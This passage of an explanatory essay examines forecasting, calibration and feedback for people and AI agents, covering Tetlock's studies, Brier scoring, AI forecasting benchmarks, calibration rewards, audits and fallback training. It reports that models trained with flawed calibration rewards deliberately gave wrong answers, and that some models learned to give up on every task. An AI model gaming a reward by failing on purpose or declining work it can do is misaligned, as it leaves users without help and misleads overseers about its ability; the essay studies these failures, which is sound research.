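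Mars's evidence does not support his claim that human experts "reliably underperform novices" on such problems. Tetlock's political experts did about as well as newspaper readers. Mars also notes that surgeons recommend surgery more often than internists do, which shows that training shapes judgment but not that a beginner would judge better. Nobody can know whether the financial system would have fared better with models built by people who had never studied physics.

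Mars's argument about AI is a hypothesis. He reports no new results and describes his AI examples as theoretical illustrations that need testing. He also assumes that the parts of an AI system specialize by subject, as professions do. In one common design, called mixture of experts, the system chooses parts separately for each word or fragment of a word, so they might specialize in something else, such as grammar or punctuation. The name "expert" is not evidence that the parts have expertise in the human sense.

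He argues that standard warning signs would miss these errors, because the wrong part would be as confident as the right one and several parts might make the same mistake together. Yet he proposes to detect the errors partly by watching for disagreement among the parts and for low confidence. He suggests first training the system on borderline cases so that it learns to be unsure about them. That could work for known borders, but someone has to label the cases, and the dangerous ones would be those that nobody had thought to label.

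The agents in the two research projects only partly fit his description. They were skilled at engineering but went wrong in the neighboring work of choosing what to study, and one agent drew a general conclusion from a few failed tests. But their papers were not smoothly confident. David Africa, who graded one of the papers, complained that it was "dense and heavily hedged", with so many qualifications that he could hardly tell what the agent had done.

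## Can AI forecast events that human experts could not?

Political and economic forecasting is the standard example of work in which experience does not help. In 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about the next few months, but skilled people could already forecast that far ahead. Experts did worst on questions about the more distant future, and nobody has yet shown that AI does better there.

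### What Tetlock measured

Philip Tetlock, whose results Kahneman and Klein cite, collected forecasts from 284 government officials, professors, journalists and other experts between 1984 and 2003. He reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. For each question, experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10 (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*). For example, the outcomes might be economic growth below 1.75 percent, above 3.25 percent, or in between. The Long Now Foundation (2007) gives a total of 28,000 forecasts, and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The larger figure probably counts each of the three ratings separately.

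PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019), an opinion column, says the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and worse than a statistical model. It also says that monkeys throwing darts would have beaten them, which contradicts that summary. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said his main finding was that political experts are "pretty seriously overconfident."

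The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on how much they knew. Borrowing labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called experts who explain most events with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily "foxes". The foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to build a convincing case for whatever their big idea implied.

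Kahneman and Klein took results like these as a sign that long-range political forecasting is close to a zero-validity task, though poor feedback could also explain them. If the experts beat chance and the statistical model beat the experts, the outcomes were at least partly predictable. But the averages combine near-term and longer-term questions, so the predictability may have come mostly from the near-term ones.

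### Scoring a probability

To find out whether feedback would help, researchers needed a way to score forecasts. The usual one is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

*Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, with prices on Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells the superforecasters' forecasts. In Iowa the superforecasters gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52 percent chance, and Polymarket gave him 43 percent. Turek won, so the superforecasters scored (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23 and Polymarket scored (0.43 − 1)²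 = 0.32, where lower is better.

Over 16 races, the superforecasters averaged 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, assuming the Democrat won Alaska, which was still undecided. Iowa accounts for about two-fifths of that gap. Much of the rest comes from Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters were also more confident in Democrats who won. They may have made one good judgment about the national mood rather than three about separate races.

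The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Researchers can split it into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. In the earlier example, it rains in the town on 30 days out of 100, so uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The three forecasters would score as follows.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
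|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30 percent every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Says 60 percent on some days and 10 percent on others, and is right about both | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Says 60 percent before every wet day and 40 percent before every dry one | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Low validity limits only discrimination, so if forecasters get better at that part, the task must have had something to learn.

Unlike right-or-wrong scoring, the Brier score does not reward confident guesses. Someone who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and a worse score of 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

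### The forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament on geopolitical questions. Five teams forecast hundreds of events, generally between a month and a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won the tournament.

Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2014 that they had randomly assigned volunteers to receive training in probability or not, and to work alone or in teams. They also put the top 2 percent of the first year's forecasters in elite teams. Training, teamwork and the elite teams all improved calibration and discrimination. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of training had improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over four years of tournaments. Practice also contributed to accuracy.

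Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues. In the study, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance.

So short-range political forecasting is not a zero-validity task, and some of the poor performance comes from how people go about it. Tetlock said in the Wharton interview that the new data put his old results in a new light because they showed that it was possible to find and develop talent. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from feedback, because the experiments varied training and teamwork but did not compare people who saw their scores with people who didn't. The questions also rarely covered events more than a year away, so the results give no reason to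 revise Kahneman and Klein's view of long-range forecasting.

### Practicing on the past

Developers can train a model on past questions so that they don't have to wait for outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this with a fairly small model and 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was still open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model then gave a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score.

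The model saw the questions in chronological order. It saw each one only once, because on a second pass it would have been memorizing the outcomes. The researchers also trained a version on 100,000 extra questions written by software, and combined seven of its answers to each test question. The test used 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
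| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The model after training, seven answers combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, though some of the gain came from the extra questions and from combining answers. The best version trained on only the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The market was still far more accurate than any of the models. Three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the extra questions.

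The result most relevant to the argument about feedback is that a common training method can make models overconfident. The model answers each question several times, and the software divides the rewards by how much they vary on that question. Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance, and the model answers "90 percent" once and "100 percent" once. If the event happens, the second answer earns 0.01 more. If it doesn't, the second answer earns 0.19 less. If nine of ten such events happen, the second answer gains 0.09 on those nine and loses 0.19 on the other. But after the division, all the gaps are the same size, so the nine gains outweigh the one loss and training favors the overconfident answer.

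With this method, 39.3 percent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers dropped the division, that share fell to 7.9 percent, though the answers sometimes turned into gibberish. Both runs used the same outcomes and differed only in how the software turned them into rewards.

Later work trains models to find their own information. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a larger model that learned when to search for more evidence from outcomes. Its calibration error fell by 31 percent, its accuracy rose, and its searches dropped from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

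### How the answer leaks in

Practice on past events teaches forecasting only if the model doesn't already know what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways in which the outcome can reach it:

- **The choice of question.** In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who met the question in a 2025 test of settled questions could deduce that the answer was no. In one published dataset, at least 10 percent of the questions were trivial for this kind of reason.
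- **The search engine.** A search limited to the months before October 2024 returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated results can give hints, because today's search engines rank old pages by what later became important.
- **The model's own memory.** Developers publish a date after which a model is supposed to know nothing, but this date is only approximate. GPT-4o denied knowing of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to that month, it gave the correct date. (It could have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.)

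Memory is the hardest of these to control. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that cleaning a test dataset does not help if the model learned the answers in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives an example from economics. A model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank may seem to infer that inflation is about to rise, when it has already read commentary from 2022.

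As precautions, Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions that came after the last training question had settled, kept only questions originally due to close by the time they built the dataset, and had another model look for articles that gave away the answer. Paleka and colleagues warn that chronological training still does not fully imitate forecasting the more distant future.

The alternative is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that writes about 2,000 new questions a day, stores the model's forecasts, and trains the model on each one after the event. The model can't have seen the answers, but developers have to wait for them, and they can shorten the wait only by choosing questions that settle soon. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the training questions that the researchers wrote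 settled within three to seven days. Training on such questions gives a model excellent feedback on forecasts about the coming week, but no feedback on forecasts about the next decade.

### How AI compares with the best people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. Half of the questions come from databases, such as stock prices, where a program's speed with data is an advantage. The others come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events, and Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on those too.

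The institute acknowledged that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with the AI systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing systems that keep improving with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

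Another problem with the market questions is that both human and AI forecasters could see an earlier market price for each one, so a system could do well by copying it. *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), calculates what score copying would get. Epoch AI explains that on the benchmark's scale, an uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100.

| Forecaster, market questions only | Score |
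|---|---|
| The benchmark's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of entries tested, and Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The benchmark's own models did little better than chance when they weren't shown the price, which suggests that much of their apparent skill came from the people who had placed the bets.

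Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids this problem by hiding the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, or "bots". Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest results.

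| Season | Bot team's score | Were the professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Metaculus cautions that a result this close does not prove a tie. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its margin of error ranged from bots leading by 2.4 points to trailing by 4.9. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

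The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to the public. An AI system won it for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, told reporters he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His system beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, called results like these "more like exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head contests.

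Trading profits are weaker evidence. According to Hindustan Times, one AI developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in the site's history, so it is an extreme result from a very large group of traders. Developers whose systems lost money have little reason to mention it.

These results fit the prediction that agents do well where outcomes are scored, but they can't show that scoring caused the improvement. Much of the improvement came from better general-purpose models, which developers trained for many other kinds of work. The training experiment by Turtel and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of scoring, because it compared the same model before and after it learned from outcomes.

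### Beyond the next few months

The Cup covers about four months, and the questions in the spring contest between bots and professionals were resolved within a similar period, so none of these results tests Kahneman and Klein's claim about forecasts made years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasts that far ahead, though capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

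The systems will answer long-range questions anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one for the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes of research, the system estimated 7 percent and gave sensible reasons, such as the large number of viruses that cause colds. The estimate may be good, but the system's good record on four-month questions is weak evidence for it.

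Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, mentions only one piece of long-range evidence, a study of 25-year forecasts by humans. AI skill at that range therefore remains unproven. It may not carry over to policy questions either. About a year before the article, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

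Even skill at short-range forecasting can fail when a field changes quickly. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. This has led both people and AI systems to underestimate AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

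Replaying history could in principle supply the missing feedback on long-range forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from a model and ask it to forecast what came next. Developers could try this by training a model only on old text, but they would have to exclude every later document, and they would soon run short of separate periods to test. A century contains only four separate 25-year periods, and thousands of questions about the same period are not independent tests, because one war or depression can determine many of the answers.

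If such a model failed, it would be hard to tell whether it was a poor forecaster or the task was impossible. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Nobody knows where the equivalent limit lies for politics. Better AI forecasters could help find it if their accuracy kept improving for near events but stopped improving for events beyond some point in the future.

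## Which remedies for people would also work for agents?

Volunteers in the forecasting tournaments got better at a kind of work that experts had long done badly. Psychologists and managers have tried other remedies for poor judgment, and developers can try a version of most of them on agents. Some supply the missing feedback, and others help people cope without it.

### Teaching people to state honest odds

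Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and asked how sure they were of each answer. After every session, a researcher spent five to ten minutes showing each person how their confidence compared with how often they had been right. Calibration improved a lot, almost entirely after the first of these talks. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

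Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took the speed of this learning as a sign that people had only adjusted the numbers they reported. Someone who used to say 90 percent might now say 75, which makes her less overconfident but no better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones.

Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, asked people to forecast football games. Those told how well their probabilities matched the results became better calibrated, again in a single jump, while those told only the results hardly improved. In Niu and Harvey's experiments, telling people the actual inflation figure was enough to reduce overconfidence, perhaps because their forecasts were mostly too high and they could easily see that.

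Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two ways to help people make judgments about art history. Telling people how overconfident they were reduced their overconfidence but did not help them tell cases apart. Teaching them about the art helped them tell cases apart but made them more overconfident. An employer who sends staff on courses without scoring their judgments could therefore make them more skilled but also more overconfident.

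Lichtenstein later came to doubt the practical value of calibration training. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, argue that a person who never learns the outcomes should expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if she thinks the events are independent. For example, she might reasonably give each of ten candidates from one party a 60 percent chance of winning, and all ten could lose because the national mood turned against the party.

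Feedback can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on their work and people who did not. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which put a typical recipient ahead of about two-thirds of the people without it. But it made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons.

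*Feedback Interventions*, a later article by Kluger and DeNisi, suggests that this happens when feedback draws attention away from the task and toward the self. Praise and destructive criticism both weakened the effect of feedback. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who need it most may benefit least. Kluger and DeNisi advise managers to combine feedback with clear goals and to test whether it works.

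### Rewarding agents for honest odds

Developers can build calibration into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer along with its confidence, and scored it like this:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90 percent sure earns 0.99 if right and loses 0.81 if wrong. On questions that require combining several passages, ordinary training left an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The new reward cut the gap to 3 points, with almost no loss of accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with ordinary training. The improvement carried over only partly, as it did for the people in the 1980 experiments.

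This kind of scoring can backfire too. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that earned points only for calibration could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting no confidence in it. The point for a right answer removes this incentive, but only if the penalty for poor calibration isn't too heavy. The table shows the average reward for a model that gives its best answer and reports its confidence honestly.

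| Chance that its best answer is right | Damani's formula | Same formula, with the penalty tripled | Wrong on purpose, with zero confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.33 | 0 |

With the heavier penalty, the model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of being right is below two-thirds. Tan and colleagues report that models trained with flawed rewards failed on purpose on some questions in practical datasets. Kluger and DeNisi propose a different cause for people, distraction by thoughts about themselves, and there is no sign that this happened to the models. Their advice to test the feedback applies just as well, though.

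*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a similar reward on an agent doing simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent estimated its chance of finishing the task, and the reward depended on how close that estimate was to the eventual result. Before training, its average confidence was 48 percent, although only about 6 percent of its steps belonged to successful attempts. Training with four versions of the reward lowered its average confidence to between 8 and 16 percent.

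Hathidara notes that much of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Koriat and colleagues suspected something similar of their trained subjects. But the agent also got somewhat better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. Among the tenth of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent. It did not get better at recognizing which of several attempts at the same task was going wrong, although it improved a little at this in a second simulated setting. The agent was a small model, and Hathidara ran each version of the training only once.

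These rewards all need a known outcome for every answer or attempt, so developers can't use them directly in a low-feedback domain. They would have to train the agent on checkable work and hope that its honesty carries over.

### Practice in a simulated world

Hogarth and colleagues suggest building kind environments. In earlier experiments, Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the simulated results of a chance process one after another before estimating probabilities. People usually get these problems wrong, but participants' answers were quite accurate after the simulation.

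Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100, and a test detects 80 percent of cases but also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people. Only about one positive result in 13 comes from a sick person. Many people would guess that a positive result means the patient is probably ill, but someone who watches a long series of simulated patients will notice how few of the positives are sick.

Agents already practice in simulated shops, households and customer-service desks. A simulator can score every attempt and also provide what Larrick and Feiler call deliberate practice, which means working consciously on unfamiliar tasks that are relevant to future challenges. For example, an auditor may see few frauds in her career, but a simulator could put one in every tenth file.

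But the simulation has to match the job. Suppose 1 file in 10 is fraudulent in the simulation, but only 1 in 100 is at work. A warning sign that meant fraud half the time in the simulation will then mean fraud only about 8 percent of the time at work. An agent that had learned the sign correctly would still raise far too many alarms. Developers can fix this if they know the real rate, but in a low-feedback domain they may not.

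A simulator also contains its builders' beliefs. If the New York physician who thought the tongue revealed typhoid had designed a simulated hospital, an agent trained there would have received prompt, clear and frequent feedback confirming his theory. Checking a sample of the agent's real work can help reveal such errors. If the agent succeeds on 90 percent of simulated tasks but only 70 percent of similar real ones, the simulation is leaving something out.

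### Procedures and planned doubt

Written procedures and checklists can give people some of the consistency that helps formulas beat clinicians, but one list of cues helped residents and made experienced dermatologists less accurate. Larrick and Feiler mention that asking experts to reflect on a practiced skill can also make them worse at it. Written guidance may hinder capable agents in some ways too. Several of the agents Zhao and colleagues tested did worse on new tasks with their own notes than without notes.

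Breaking a judgment into parts can help. An interviewer who rates an applicant's reliability and technical skill separately is less likely to let one good impression decide the whole evaluation. Rubrics break up judgments for AI graders in the same way, but the graders don't score anything the rubric omits.

Klein is also known for the premortem. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that they have carried it out and it has failed badly, and each writes down reasons why. This gives people with doubts an excuse to mention them. It may also weaken the illusion of validity by bringing a story of failure to mind alongside the story of success. The exercise doesn't show which reasons are right.

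A similar remedy seems to help agents. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded only 22 percent of the time. The best-calibrated estimates came from agents told to look for bugs. Estimates made before starting also tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made after an ordinary review, though the difference was not always significant. Finished work may persuade an agent as a coherent story persuades a person. But telling an overconfident agent to find bugs could improve its calibration just by lowering its estimates, without helping anyone identify the failures.

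Developers can estimate an agent's chance of success with a formula instead of asking the agent. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), a paper from Salesforce, does this with a simple statistical model fitted to records of agents' whole runs. Across eight benchmarks, the model was better calibrated than the alternatives tested and better at telling successes from failures. The paper also reports that a general version worked well on a benchmark outside its training. Like Meehl's formulas, the model needs past cases with known outcomes.

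A separate reviewer can replace the formula, but one that shares the agent's knowledge will share many of its mistakes, as the attempts to correct Claude Haiku's grades showed.

### Checking a random sample

The worker who heard about only 5 percent of her mistakes needed about 34,000 tasks with each method to confirm that the new method had cut her error rate from 30 to 25 percent. If someone fully checked a random sample of her work, about 1,250 tasks with each method would be enough, because the checker would see every mistake in the sample.

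The sample would also include mistakes nobody complains about. Suppose, as before, that two-thirds of her mistakes are subtle and people report only blatant ones.

| | Complaints only | Random audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed with each method | About 34,000 | About 1,250 |
| Tasks someone must check, both methods together | None | About 2,500 |
| Subtle mistakes found with the old method | None | About 250 |

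At half an hour per task, 2,500 checks would take 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of one person's full-time work. A much smaller audit would still be useful. Checking 100 random tasks would take 50 hours and find about 30 mistakes, which would put her true error rate between about 21 and 39 percent. That is enough to show her that she is not right 98.5 percent of the time.

Audits can need fewer tasks for agents than for people because developers can run two versions of an agent on the same tasks. Suppose the new version gets 7 of every 100 tasks right that the old one got wrong, and gets 2 wrong that the old one got right. By the standard calculation for paired comparisons, running both versions on about 280 tasks would be enough to detect the improvement. Most of the saving disappears if the two versions tend to fail on different tasks.

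Auditors miss mistakes too. If they overlook one in five at random, they will see error rates of 24 and 20 percent instead of 30 and 25. They will need to check about a third more tasks with each version, roughly 1,680 instead of 1,250, but they will still reach the right conclusion.

It is much worse if all the auditors overlook the same kind of mistake. Suppose a new version cuts blatant mistakes from 10 to 5 percent of tasks but raises subtle ones from 20 to 27 percent. Auditors who can't see subtle mistakes will report that the error rate has halved, when it has risen from 30 to 32 percent.

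Using two independent auditors can reveal part of this problem:

estimated mistakes = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Two auditors who check the same tasks independently can estimate the total number of mistakes by multiplying their counts and dividing by the number of mistakes they both found. If 1,000 tasks contain 300 mistakes and each auditor catches 80 percent of them at random, each will find 240, with about 192 in common, and the estimate will be about 300. But if neither auditor can see 100 of the mistakes, each will find 160 of the other 200, with about 128 in common, and the estimate will be about 200. An auditor therefore needs something the worker didn't have, such as more time or knowledge of how the case turned out. Developers should also keep some audits out of training, since a model trained on every audit would be rewarded for mistakes the auditors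 miss.

Some decisions prevent anyone from seeing whether they were right, so checking the file is not enough. To audit a hiring manager, a company would have to hire a few randomly chosen applicants he had rejected. Texas did something like this by accident when it made a medical school admit 50 more students. But a court could hardly release dangerous defendants to test a judge.

### Declining and handing over

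A model rewarded only for success has no incentive to decline work outside its area, unlike the weather forecasters and engineers Klein studied.

One approach lets the user set how confident a model must be before the system shows an answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the model states its confidence, and the system withholds the answer if that confidence is below the user's threshold. A student might accept 50 percent, while a pharmacist would want 95.

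In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught the model itself when to stop. They scored a success as 1, an error as 0, and a safe fallback, such as saying "I don't know" or undoing a change, in between. If the fallback is worth 0.4, the model should try only when its chance of success is above 40 percent.

Ordinary training on this reward often failed, and in several experiments the model learned to give up every time. A model that nearly always gives up makes so few attempts that training has almost no data to correct it, much like people who never retry an option that disappointed them. Arora and colleagues changed the objective so that training still pushed strongly toward success even when the model rarely succeeded.

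| Test | Trained only to succeed | Trained to fall back when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 79.1% errors | 8.9% errors, with success 3.1 points lower |
| Minesweeper | 67.4% success, 17.0% errors | 77.4% success, 6.0% errors |

By subtraction, the cautious model must have declined nearly three-quarters of the mathematics problems. In Minesweeper, the model trained only to succeed made most of its errors late in the game, when a reckless move was its last chance of winning. Rewarding it for staying safe improved both results, possibly because careful play left it in better positions.

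The caution also seemed to carry over to subjects such as history and medicine. After training only on mathematics, the model was better at declining unanswerable questions in those subjects when it received more cautious instructions. But the models were small, and Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks. It can also be hard to say what a safe fallback is, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

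An agent in a low-feedback domain has no record from which to learn which tasks it does badly. Auditing a random sample of its work could supply one. An employer could then let the agent work alone only on the kinds of task where the audit found an acceptable error rate, and have it pass everything else to a person. This helps only if that person is better at the task, and a professional who has never had feedback on it may not be. Declining hard tasks also raises an agent's success rate without making it more skilled, just as a manager who hires only the most impressive applicants can seem a better judge of people than they are. A fair comparison of agents would therefore include how much work each one turned down.

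### Where there is little to learn

Some of these remedies need valid cues, and others are useful even without them.

| Remedy | If valid cues exist but mistakes go unreported | If there are almost no valid cues |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring stated confidence | Corrects overconfidence, once someone supplies outcomes | Still helps, by teaching the learner to give the average odds |
| Simulated practice | Builds skill, if the simulation matches the job | Can teach the odds but not how to pick winners |
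| Procedures and formulas | Remove inconsistency, but may repeat experts' mistakes | Cannot improve accuracy |
| Random audits | Find the mistakes and give the learner something to learn from | Reveal that nobody has any skill |
| Declining | Limits the damage until audits or practice build skill | Is often the best response |

An adviser with no skill who always says she is 70 percent sure which of two stocks will do better has an average Brier score of 0.29. If she learned to say "fifty-fifty", her score would improve to 0.25, but she would be no better at choosing stocks. An audit of 1,000 of her past choices would probably find that between 47 and 53 percent were right, and her clients could then stop paying for the advice.
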